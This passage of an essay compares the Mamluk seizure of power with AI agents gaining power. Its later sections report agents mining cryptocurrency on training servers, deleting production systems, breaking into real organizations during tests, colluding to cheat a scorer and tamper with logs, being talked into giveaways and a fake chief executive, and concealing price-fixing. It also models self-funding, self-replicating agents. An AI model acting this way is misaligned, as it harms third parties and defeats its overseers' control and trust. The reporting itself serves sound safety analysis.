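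Individual regiments did not keep power for long. The Bahriyya spent much of the 1250s moving between rival princes in Syria, and Lev thinks soldiers like these were closer to "rootless desperados" than to a disciplined faction. But when a group lost its iqtas, they usually went to other mamluks. Even if a post returned to the sultan every time its holder died, it could keep going to mamluks, particularly when the sultan had been one himself. The ban on inheritance made it harder for an amir to hand his post to his son, but it did nothing to stop amirs as a group from keeping the posts among themselves.

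The mamluks saw themselves as heirs of a kind. Within a year of the coup they defeated an invasion from Damascus and captured one of al-Salih's old enemies. As they led him past al-Salih's tomb, they called out to their dead master to look at his enemy. In the next century the writer al-Safadi counted the purchased soldiers as part of the household that inherited, remarking that God had kept power in the house of a later sultan, Qalawun, among his sons, his mamluks and his grandsons.

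### Sons, in-laws and the janissaries

Qalawun's sons and grandsons also give reason to doubt that the ban on inheritance worked as well as its reputation suggests. Qalawun, another of al-Salih's former mamluks, became sultan in 1279, and his family held the throne for most of the next 103 years. The third reign of his son al-Nasir Muhammad alone lasted from 1310 to 1341. That reign fits poorly with an older view, summarized in *Sending Home for Mom and Dad* (2013), that a sultan's son was a placeholder and that everyone, including the dying father, knew commanders would soon take over. The older view does fit some sons, such as Aybak's. *The Mamluk Conception of the Sultanate* (Levanoni 1994) finds that the Mamluks themselves were ambiguous about the rules of succession.

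Relatives of favored amirs rose too. Salar, a Mongol captive, became one of the leading amirs, and in 1299 his daughter married a grandson of Qalawun. In 1305 Salar's relatives came to Egypt and immediately became amirs. Yosef identifies ten mamluks of this period whose families joined them, all ten related to Qalawun's family by marriage. Most mamluks did not start a family before thirty, but these favorites usually married young, one before he was seventeen. Their sons had a good chance of becoming amirs.

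Other studies also show that some descendants of mamluks became amirs. Mazor (2014) discusses descendants of the amirs of Qalawun's regiment who became amirs themselves under al-Nasir Muhammad and later. *The Rise of Mamlūks' Descendants in the Turkish Period (648–784/1250–1382)* (2022) uses a 1377 iqta register to study mamluks' descendants then serving as amirs in Cairo. *The Awlad al-Nas and their Agency* criticizes modern historians for describing a static system that renewed its elite only by buying, training and freeing foreign slaves.

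Yosef argues that dynastic rule weakened only after 1382, when sultans from Circassia, in the Caucasus, replaced Qalawun's family. If he is right, the system came closest to a one-generation nobility more than a century after the coup. Even then, three of the Circassian sultans brought in many relatives and made them amirs.

The Ottoman sultans had a similar corps, the janissaries, infantry recruited largely from boys taken from Christian families in the Balkans. The sultans converted and trained the boys, and at first restricted marriage and kept janissaries' sons out of the corps. These limits weakened during the sixteenth century, and in the seventeenth the levy of Christian boys fell out of regular use. Sons followed fathers into the corps, along with Muslim townsmen who wanted its pay and privileges. In 1622 the janissaries helped overthrow Sultan Osman II, whom they suspected of planning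 to replace them, and his captors killed him. The corps lasted until 1826, when Sultan Mahmud II shelled its barracks after securing the loyalty of his artillery.

The janissaries admitted their sons and never replaced the Ottoman dynasty, while the Mamluks had kept most sons out of the corps and taken the throne. Whichever rule applied to sons, soldiers with common interests were stationed close to the palace, and the ruler had too little other force to oppose them.

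### Why rulers create officials they cannot remove

Bad luck and poor judgment explain some of al-Salih's difficulties, but the economist Roger Myerson thinks that even a careful ruler will tend to end up with entrenched officials. *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy* (Myerson, 2015) models a prince who relies on governors. Myerson explained the model with invented numbers in a lecture at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings.

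At any moment a governor can behave well, steal secretly or rebel openly. The prince cannot see theft, only crises, which happen occasionally under an honest governor and more often under a corrupt one. A crisis therefore gives him reason to suspect the governor but does not prove that the governor stole.

The prince controls the governor through her credit, meaning the value today of all the rewards she can still expect from him. To her it is wealth, and to him it is a debt. Stealing is worth 1 a year to her. An honest governor has a crisis about once in ten years, a yearly rate of 0.1, and a corrupt one has crises at a rate of 0.3. To make theft unprofitable, the prince has to reduce her credit after each crisis by

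$$\tau = \frac{\gamma}{\beta - \alpha} = \frac{1}{0.3 - 0.1} = 5,$$

where $\gamma$ is the yearly gain from theft, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the crisis rates under honest and corrupt government. Stealing for a year brings her 1 but adds 0.2 to the expected number of crises, each of which costs her 5, so she gains nothing by it.

She is most likely to rebel just after a crisis, when she knows a penalty is coming. Rebellion is worth 5 to her, so she would rebel if the penalty left her with a credit below 5. She therefore always needs a credit of at least 10 while she is in her province.

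The cheapest way for the prince to provide this credit is to pay late, because promised pay keeps motivating a governor until she receives it. He therefore pays a new governor nothing at first. Her credit grows with interest at 5% a year, plus an allowance for the risk of undeserved penalties. When it reaches 25, the most she can trust him to owe, he begins to pay her well. This takes about eleven years if no crisis occurs.

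| Credit when a crisis occurs | Credit after the penalty | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | She keeps her post but goes unpaid for about 3 years |
| 15 | 10 | She keeps her post but goes unpaid for about 11 years |
| 12 | 7 | The prince tries her at court; she has a 70% chance of returning with a credit of 10, and otherwise loses her post |
| 10 | 5 | The prince tries her at court; her chance of returning is 50% |

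The periods without pay are calculated on the assumption that no further crisis occurs. The prince leaves the verdict to chance because an official certain of dismissal would be left with nothing and would rebel before the trial. An even chance of returning with a credit of 10 is worth 5 to her, the same as rebellion.

A governor with a credit of 25 can lose her post only after several crises close together. In the long run, the prince dismisses about 0.03% of governors each year, compared with 5% if they trusted him to owe only 10. A new dynasty starts out rich because it has not yet paid what it promised. Decades later, it owes a great deal to an aristocracy that it almost never removes, although the aristocrats are no more able than anyone else.

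Replacing governors is expensive because a new governor also needs a credit of 10. In the example she has only 1 to pay for her post, so each appointment adds 9 to the prince's net debts. Once a governor is on trial, however, the prince would rather dismiss her than reinstate her, because he would owe 10 either way and a replacement would pay him 1. Governors would rebel if they expected him to dismiss them for this gain, so he has to hold trials in front of other high officials, who can see whether he is being fair.

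Governors' trust in the prince also affects corruption. In a version of the example where each crisis costs him 9, he does better to tolerate theft by new governors if the most they trust him to owe is less than 12.4. He can then promise them so little future reward that keeping all of them honest costs more than the crises it would prevent. He lets them steal until they have built up enough credit with him to have something to lose.

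The officials who watch the trials can also remove the prince. In *Local Politics in Nations and Empires*, Myerson (2024) argues that a leader can recruit supporters only if they are organized well enough to bring him down when he breaks his promises. Al-Salih's officers were such a group, and his son Turan Shah threatened to cancel what al-Salih had promised them. Myerson describes Louis XIV of France scheming in a similar way against nobles who had served his father and grandfather. In 1293, amirs killed another sultan, one of Qalawun's sons. An anonymous medieval writer explained that the sultan had promoted no one and shown no loyalty to those who served him.

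Myerson's argument also suggests why rulers might weaken a ban on inheritance. Officials care about their children, so a ruler can reward them more cheaply by promising the children good posts, which delays payment by a generation. An amir who could pass nothing on would want his whole reward in his own lifetime. This argument fits Yosef's finding that the sultans decided whose relatives could come to Egypt and nearly always chose relatives of amirs who had married into the sultan's family.

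The model treats each governor separately and assumes a fixed limit on how far governors trust the prince. Myerson admits he fixed the limit to keep the mathematics manageable. The model can therefore explain why al-Salih's officers had so much to lose, but not how they managed to act together against his son.

### The Mamluks as a precedent for AI takeover

*al-Mamluk Takeover*, a 2025 essay that is comic in tone but serious in argument, reads the coup as an early case of what some people fear from AI. The Mamluks went through 10 to 15 years of training designed to make them loyal. They obeyed at first and took on more and more of the state's work. They seized power during a wartime succession, when institutions were weak, and then took control of their own recruitment and training, which the essay compares to AI systems copying and adapting themselves without human help. It concludes that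 loyalty at the start does not guarantee loyalty later. The Mamluks could take over without superhuman intelligence because they were better at their jobs than anyone else and acted together in a crisis.

Several of its historical claims conflict with specialist work.

| Claim in the essay | Specialist evidence |
|---|---|
| Al-Salih bought 1,000 boys and formed them into the Bahriyya | One chronicler gives the figure of 1,000 for the purchase of 1230; Lev doubts that those were the men al-Salih promoted a decade later |
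| The Mamluks defeated the crusaders while he lay dying in Cairo | He had died at al-Mansura eleven weeks before the battle there |
| The Mamluks were perfectly obedient at first | Most of al-Salih's mamluks deserted him when he lost Damascus |
| The Ayyubids took no precautions | Al-Kamil removed his own son as heir after the son bought mamluks |
| Short reigns kept any one family from gaining dynastic control | Qalawun's family ruled for most of the period from 1279 to 1382 |

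The essay also says the Bahriyya played the decisive role against the crusaders. The chronicler Ibn Wasil credited al-Salih's mamluks with the victory at al-Mansura, but Lev finds nothing to corroborate this and thinks Ibn Wasil wanted to present them as the sultan's true heirs. Lev thinks mamluks were too few in this period to decide battles and mattered mainly because rulers chose amirs from among them.

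The essay's main conclusion still holds after these corrections, because the training did not make the officers loyal to al-Salih's heir, Turan Shah. The evidence is much weaker for the idea that the Mamluks patiently gathered power and then struck together. They killed Turan Shah after he threatened their positions, and within four years they were killing each other. The case is better evidence of the danger of a change of principal than of long-term plotting.

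Some readers enjoyed the essay, and one said it provided useful "intuition pumps", or examples that help people think about a problem. Another quoted Peter Turchin, who studies why states break down, on the advantages of excluding sons. Turchin argues that the number of mamluks bought set the size of the elite, so Egypt never had too many nobles competing for too few posts, and the regime even survived the Black Death. The regime did last, but its rulers were less secure, with 47 sultans in 267 years by the essay's own count. Some sons and in-laws also became amirs, which suggests that purchases alone did not limit the elite's size.

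A third reader observed that the Mamluks needed many soldiers because one person can do only so much, and asked whether an AI elite would be one large model or many smaller ones. If many models fought each other, people might suffer whichever side won.

The essay suggests that the takeover turned out well, since the Mamluks stopped the Mongols and made Cairo one of the great cities of the medieval world. One reply objected that the Mamluks had practical reasons to want a flourishing country, whereas AI systems able to do all the work would not need people and would have to care about them for their own sake. The difference is serious because the Mamluks lived on revenue from land that other people farmed. But depending on their subjects did not always make them gentle. Ibn al-Amid, a chronicler who had worked in the government's army office, wrote that Aybak used violence to terrorize the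 population and make a new kind of tax easier to collect.

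## AI agents and resources: diverted computing power and access that outlives the job

A Mamluk amir lived on revenue that the sultan had granted and could take back. An AI agent similarly depends on computing power that its principal normally supplies and can switch off. During its training, ROME, an AI model built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, used some of its developers' computing power to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. Mining means doing calculations that a digital currency's network rewards with new coins.

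### Mining on the training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report mostly about how the team built ROME, disclosed the episode, and the story spread widely in March 2026. ROME was being trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It could use tools and run code, but only inside sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems.

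Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. The team had seen no sign of a problem in its own training measurements. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the alerts matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

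In the most serious case, the agent connected an Alibaba server to an outside computer, using a type of connection that can let someone get past a firewall. It also diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining, which raised the team's costs. The team's account omits how much computing power the agent diverted and whether the mining earned anything.

The team responded mainly with more training. It built a system that planted temptations in ordinary tasks, such as a coding job that nudged the agent toward changing protected system files. It then produced examples of an agent finishing such tasks safely and trained ROME on them. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* adds that the team put tighter restrictions on the model. Restrictions would be more dependable than training because they limit what an agent can do even if the training fails.

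There is good evidence that the agent did these things without being prompted to and that its tasks did not require them. We can only guess at its motive. The team calls the mining and the outside connection "instrumental side effects" of learning to use tools. "Instrumental" suggests that the agent took resources as a means to some further end, but the team doesn't identify one. The model may instead have come across mining programs in the code it was trained on and tried them out, since reinforcement learning depends on trying different actions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the agent ever tried to keep or spend the proceeds. Axios's headline goes further than either explanation. The team describes an outgoing connection, not a model moving itself to another computer.

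### Access that nobody takes back

An agent can also end up with more access than it should have without doing anything, if a company gives it credentials and later stops using the agent without revoking them. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by the security company Arrakis, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the agents that were switched on had not run in the previous 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days, but they still had their credentials and connections. Arrakis's chief executive said that "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it".

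The 76% figure probably overstates how many agents are abandoned, because some agents run only once a quarter and would look dormant after 60 days. A quarterly agent should run at least once in 180 days, so the 44% figure is safer.

Someone else might use an idle agent's access. About a quarter of the dormant agents would start in response to a request from outside the organization, even if they could not verify the sender. Nineteen percent of agents used keys that never expired. An expiration date would at least limit how long someone could misuse a key.

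Arrakis has an interest in making idle agents look dangerous, and its customers may not be typical of companies that use agents. It announced the results in a press release, which Hackread published as *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026).

Nudge Security, a second security company with a similar interest, also used data from its own customers. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that the median organization with any agents had seven, and that many agents ran on the login of the employee who had built them. An agent that a sales manager builds can therefore read whatever she can read, and the company's records show her name beside things the agent did. The agent may keep her access after she moves to another job, whereas a Qing magistrate's authority over his county passed to his successor when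 the court moved him.

Markovic also describes how attackers exploited such permissions in 2025. They stole access tokens that companies had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool, and used them to take data from hundreds of those companies. These permissions last until someone revokes them, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool.

An agent still in use can also carry permissions from one task into another. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. One kind, "overextension of delegated authority", occurs when a permission granted for one purpose gradually extends to others. It appeared in 44 incidents, and in 28 of those the agent was acting largely on its own.

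One of the 28 involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which was fixing a bug in December 2025. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, which took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Such a change normally needed two people's approval, to stop anyone from acting alone. Kiro had not gathered any access for itself, but it had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it make the change without that approval. Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterward.

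Another agent, built with the coding tool Cursor, had a token that the company PocketOS had issued for managing internet domains. The token also allowed the agent to delete live data, and it erased the company's main database and backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues classify this as a failure to allow time for intervention, but the incident also shows that an agent can have much more access than its principal realizes.

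The study's 695 cases came from two databases of incidents that had caused harm or public controversy, and the researchers warn that their counts do not show how common each failure is. They also checked 280 randomly chosen records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, all of which fit its existing categories. That rate suggests that the search missed about 230 relevant incidents.

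Arrakis counted opportunities for harm, most of which may never lead to any, while Wang and colleagues counted harm that had already attracted attention. A company cannot use either count to estimate how likely a forgotten permission is to cause damage, but removing one that nobody needs takes very little effort.

### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026, models from several developers entered outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three such incidents. In each, Claude had to break into a fictional machine and retrieve a secret. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and it broke into the systems of three real organizations. TechSpot reports that the incidents involved six runs and three models: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal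 research system.

In these incidents, the models seem to have overreached while searching for the flag, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that they were gathering access for later. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment. A model recognized a real target and stopped without prompting in only one of the three incidents, according to a company statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it also agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

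Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so a misconfiguration cannot explain what the model did. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to put pressure on the person who maintained it. Fake accounts are a little closer to accumulation, because an account can outlast the job it was made for, but the model seems to have made them to get past one person.

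In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident during a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They used about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI but took no payment, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

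The agents were taking a hacking test named ExploitGym, each in its own sandbox. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes what they did:

1. About 1,200 agents helped each other cheat through a message board that OpenAI had not approved.
2. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test.
3. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept their cheats, and some of these attempts involved tampering with logs.
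4. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and 700 agents joined it.

The investigators thought the attack was "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". That makes it overreach too, since the agents were trying to get a better result on the test they had been set. But they also built up shared knowledge by exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, so an agent in one sandbox could use what another had worked out. Replacing a single agent would have left that knowledge in place.

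The agents attacked the scorer and the logs, which OpenAI relied on to judge their work, so they were trying to control what their principal knew. Control of information is part of a power base, even when an agent seeks it only to get a higher score. One of the investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence in a personal capacity, called the attack "a major warning shot".

### An agent that pays its own bills

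All these agents still ran on computing power that someone else was paying for. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as one that earns enough to keep running and needs no continuing human involvement. They do not recommend building one, but argue that most of the parts already exist. An agent could do freelance work, take payment into a cryptocurrency wallet and rent servers with the money. Whoever has the wallet's secret key controls it, so the agent would not need a bank account in a person's name.

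They describe four levels of independence, each of which makes the agent harder to stop.

| Level | What the agent can do | What stopping it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools with a sponsor's money and accounts | Ending the program or revoking its credentials |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | Shutting down the server or account it runs on |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on other servers | Shutting down copies faster than new ones start |
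| 4 | Change its own methods and code | Doing the same while it adapts to each countermeasure |

An agent reaches the second level when

$$R \ge C,$$

where $R$ is the revenue it can expect over a period, such as a week, and $C$ is everything it spends in that time on running the model, outside tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts.

Above this point, a feedback loop becomes possible. The agent spends its surplus on more computing power, uses that to run another copy, and the copy earns a surplus too. In a simplified version of the loop, the number of copies grows each week by

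$$g = \frac{R - C}{K} - s,$$

where $R$ is what one copy earns in a week, $C$ is what it costs to run, $K$ is the cost of setting up a new copy and $s$ is the share of copies that others shut down. The numbers in the table are invented, with $C$ at $100 and $K$ at $200.

| Weekly earnings per copy | Share shut down each week | Weekly change in the number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | 5% | Grows by 5% |
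| $120 | 15% | Shrinks by 5% |
| $105 | 5% | Shrinks by 2.5% |

At 5% a week, the number of copies would double in about 14 weeks. A modest fall in earnings or a faster rate of shutdowns would reverse the growth. This growth rate also depends on the hundredth copy earning as much as the first. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. A hundred copies of it would compete for the same readers.

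They also have doubts, because small errors add up over a long job, an agent that changes its own code can damage abilities it already had, and no benchmark compares what agents earn with what they cost. They cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. The best agents had succeeded only 2.5% of the time. That 2025 figure is out of date, but even a high score wouldn't show that the work was profitable, because the index does not subtract the cost of running the agent.

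Examples of agents seeking income on their own are still scarce. Axios mentions one, built by the engineer Dan Botero, that set out to find a job without prompting. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, includes among possible failures groups of agents that copy themselves or take over shared infrastructure.

A human could also have reasons to keep such an agent running. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the earnings. Each copy might keep all it earns, all copies might share a wallet that the developer can empty, or each copy might send the developer a share of its surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. The developer would then lose income by shutting the agents down, much as the Spanish Crown lost money when it dismissed someone who had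 bought an office.

### Companies run by AI

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, would deliberately let AI agents control assets. They worry that when an AI causes harm, a court may be unable to work out which one did it, because agents can copy themselves, work in groups and disappear. They propose a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. AI systems would run it, but people would own it, and the law would require those owners to identify themselves.

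Every action by an A-corp would need a digital certificate. The AI system in charge could pass on limited permissions, for instance letting one copy of itself spend up to $100. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the certificate to the A-corp and its owners without having to decide whether copies of a model count as one agent or several.

For Arbel and colleagues, an A-corp's assets are supposed to make its agents behave. An agent needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve any goal. The A-corp would hold those resources where a court could find and confiscate them after a harmful act, so a competent agent would avoid causing harm even if it cared nothing for the law. Arbel and colleagues add that a person can turn only so much food into thought, whereas an agent with more computing power can run more copies, reason for longer and remember more. They see this link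 between resources and capacity as a reason why confiscation would work, while Qu and colleagues see it as what could let an agent escape control.

AI agents now have no assets to forfeit if they misbehave, and the proposal would give them some. In Myerson's model of governors, those with the most to lose are the most reliable, but the prince almost never removes them. A wealthy A-corp might be equally hard to close, since it could afford a long legal defense and its owners would lose money if it shut down.

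One objection is that an AI system might behave well only until it is strong enough to misbehave. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents without a legal way to acquire resources would look for less visible ones. They add that an A-corp with good prospects has less to gain from breaking the rules, and that other A-corps would want to protect the legal order they profit from. The last reply is the weakest, since Egypt's Mamluks fought each other constantly yet kept most of the high posts among themselves.

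Another objection is that A-corps could gradually take control of much of the economy. Proponents answer that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to a few AI companies instead. Governments could tax A-corps, and voters could limit their size or ban them from critical industries. These controls would work only while voters had more political influence than the A-corps' owners.

The leverage also depends on agents having no other source of money or computing power. A self-sovereign agent with its own wallet would have little reason to register, so Arbel and colleagues want the law to eventually require registration and penalize businesses that deal with agents without checking their credentials. Such a rule could stop an unregistered agent from renting a server, but it would not have stopped ROME, which mined on processors its developers had already paid for.

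## AI agents and relationships: the withdrawal of GPT-4o and a shop agent swayed by customers

A company can switch off an AI model, but it has much less control over how people feel about the model. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and users objected so strongly that the company restored it within days. GPT-4o mostly answered people in conversation rather than running by itself for weeks, but many users had relied on it for months.

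### Withdrawn, restored and retired

On August 7, OpenAI released GPT-5 and made it the default in ChatGPT. Most users lost GPT-4o at the same moment, without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit. Some people had relied on GPT-4o for their work, and others missed the model itself. One user, whose post received 10,000 upvotes, wrote that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life.

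By Sunday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to bring the model back. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than to earlier technologies, and that suddenly withdrawing models that users needed for their work had been a mistake. Only paying subscribers got GPT-4o back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

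On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Their feedback had shaped two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users could now choose a friendlier tone. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used.

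Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered about 700 million in August 2025, would be 700,000 people, though the daily number was probably lower. The percentage is presumably of all ChatGPT users, including the many without a subscription who could not choose GPT-4o, so the share among those who could choose it would be higher.

Petitions to keep the model had circulated since the first withdrawal, but they did not prevent the second. A few days before the deadline, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to build their own replacements.

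### A study of the protest

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined the protest on the social network X by collecting public English-language posts tagged #keep4o between August 6 and 14. After removing duplicates and posts without words, Lai had 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of them, and one account wrote 79.

Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27% of posts showed attachment to the model, for example by calling it a friend or a source of comfort. About 13% showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, and 6% showed both. Most posts fitted none of the ten themes.

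The 13% figure probably overstates how many people depended on GPT-4o for work. Only 55 posts, fewer than 4%, were coded for productivity. Most of the other posts in the 13% seem to have been coded for feeling respected and understood by the model, which is closer to affection. Still, some people described serious losses at work. One user, who had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business, called its removal without notice a huge blow.

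Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights. To test this, Lai used lists of words and phrases to find posts about lost choice, about rights, and about grief or betrayal.

| Language about lost choice | Posts | Share with rights language | Share with grief or betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a mild complaint such as "without warning" | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
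| Explicit, such as "can't choose" | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive, such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Rights language was more common only in the last group, where it appeared in 16 of 31 posts. The word list also identified only about a tenth of the posts in which human readers saw a loss of choice. Lai tried to keep the lists separate, but "removed without consent" is an example of coercive language and "consent" of rights language, so a single phrase may have put some posts in both groups.

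The loss of choice is a plausible explanation for the protest, but the evidence for it is thin, mainly because Lai sampled only people who had posted under the protest's hashtag. Better word lists would not solve this problem. To test the explanation, a researcher would also need to study users who lost GPT-4o and stayed silent. The sample also cannot show what share of ChatGPT's users felt attached to the model, and people who post in public may exaggerate their grief. Lai acknowledges these limits and describes the result as an association, although the paper's abstract calls the loss of choice "a key catalyst".

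### Whether GPT-4o had a power base

GPT-4o's users made it harder to remove. Nearly half of the replies in Lai's sample went to Altman or OpenAI, who could reverse the decision and did so in three days. The model then stayed in ChatGPT for another six months before OpenAI removed it. The users also influenced later models, because OpenAI tried to build in more of what they missed about GPT-4o.

There is no evidence that GPT-4o sought this support. A model can produce language that invites attachment. Wang and colleagues give the example of a two-hour conversation in February 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him and insisted that he did not love his wife. The simpler explanation for the loyalty to GPT-4o is that many people enjoyed its warm, people-pleasing style. OpenAI may not have planned the details of that style. The Decoder's *New research suggests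 AI model updates are now "significant social events"* cites an OpenAI developer who said that a model's personality changes with every training run because of random factors.

The protest would have affected OpenAI in much the same way if the model had encouraged it. Users' support for a model is most dangerous when they like the trait that the company needs to correct. A model that agrees too readily is pleasant to talk to, but it can reinforce a delusion. Platformer cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations posted online, which found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional or false claims to users who appeared to believe them. OpenAI said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree. Some users may have experienced this improvement as the loss of a friend. A company that expects another protest could decide to leave a similar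 fault uncorrected.

The users had a good case too. They delegated work to GPT-4o, so they were principals as well as followers, and some were paying for a service that changed overnight. Losing a tool or a companion without notice harms people, whether or not the model can feel anything in return. Platformer argued that companies should give users at least several months to change models, except where a model might cause catastrophic harm. Lai suggested archives, continued access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one.

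OpenAI gave 15 days' notice the second time. Its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3. Notice gives people time to adapt, but it will not stop them from grieving. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it would shut off three Claude 3 models in two months, and about 200 people still held a funeral for Claude 3 in a San Francisco warehouse.

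### A shop that gave things away

GPT-4o's users pressured its developer, but people can also influence an agent directly. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, restocked it. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set prices, kept notes and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its instructions were to make a profit.

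The customers were Anthropic employees, and they immediately tried to make it misbehave. Claudius refused to tell them how to make harmful substances, but it gave in when they asked for discounts. It handed out numerous discount codes, let people use them to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee asked whether a 25% staff discount made sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed that it was a problem and announced that it would eliminate the codes, but it began offering them again within days, and the shop lost money.

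Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests. Claudius's customers could get a discount just by asking, though they had none of the special knowledge that made a Qing magistrate depend on his clerks.

The next round of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had software for keeping track of customers and could always see what it had paid for its stock. It also had a boss, a second AI agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests for lenient treatment. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved about eight lenient requests for each one it refused. Some nights the two agents chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared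 many weaknesses.

Procedures seem to have helped more. Anthropic told Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates became longer but more realistic. Weeks with losses mostly disappeared during the second round. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period, and the employees had also begun to tire of asking for deals, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

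Employees could still persuade Claudius to make worse mistakes than a discount that cost a few dollars. During a vote on a name for the new boss, one employee claimed, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. The employee then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive, which changed whose orders it was prepared to follow, and the people running the experiment had to take back control.

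Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop in their own newsroom. The reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). They tried both the original and the improved setup, so their success doesn't clearly show whether the improvements worked.

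### Harder bargainers

Newer models can bargain much harder, at least against each other. The Ukrainian news article *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a test in which Andon Labs had models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but told Sol it would not report the scheme to management.

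Each model was told to earn more than the others, so this behavior served its goal. But a real owner would probably want to know about a price-fixing scheme, and an agent that bargains hard can still hide such things from its principal.

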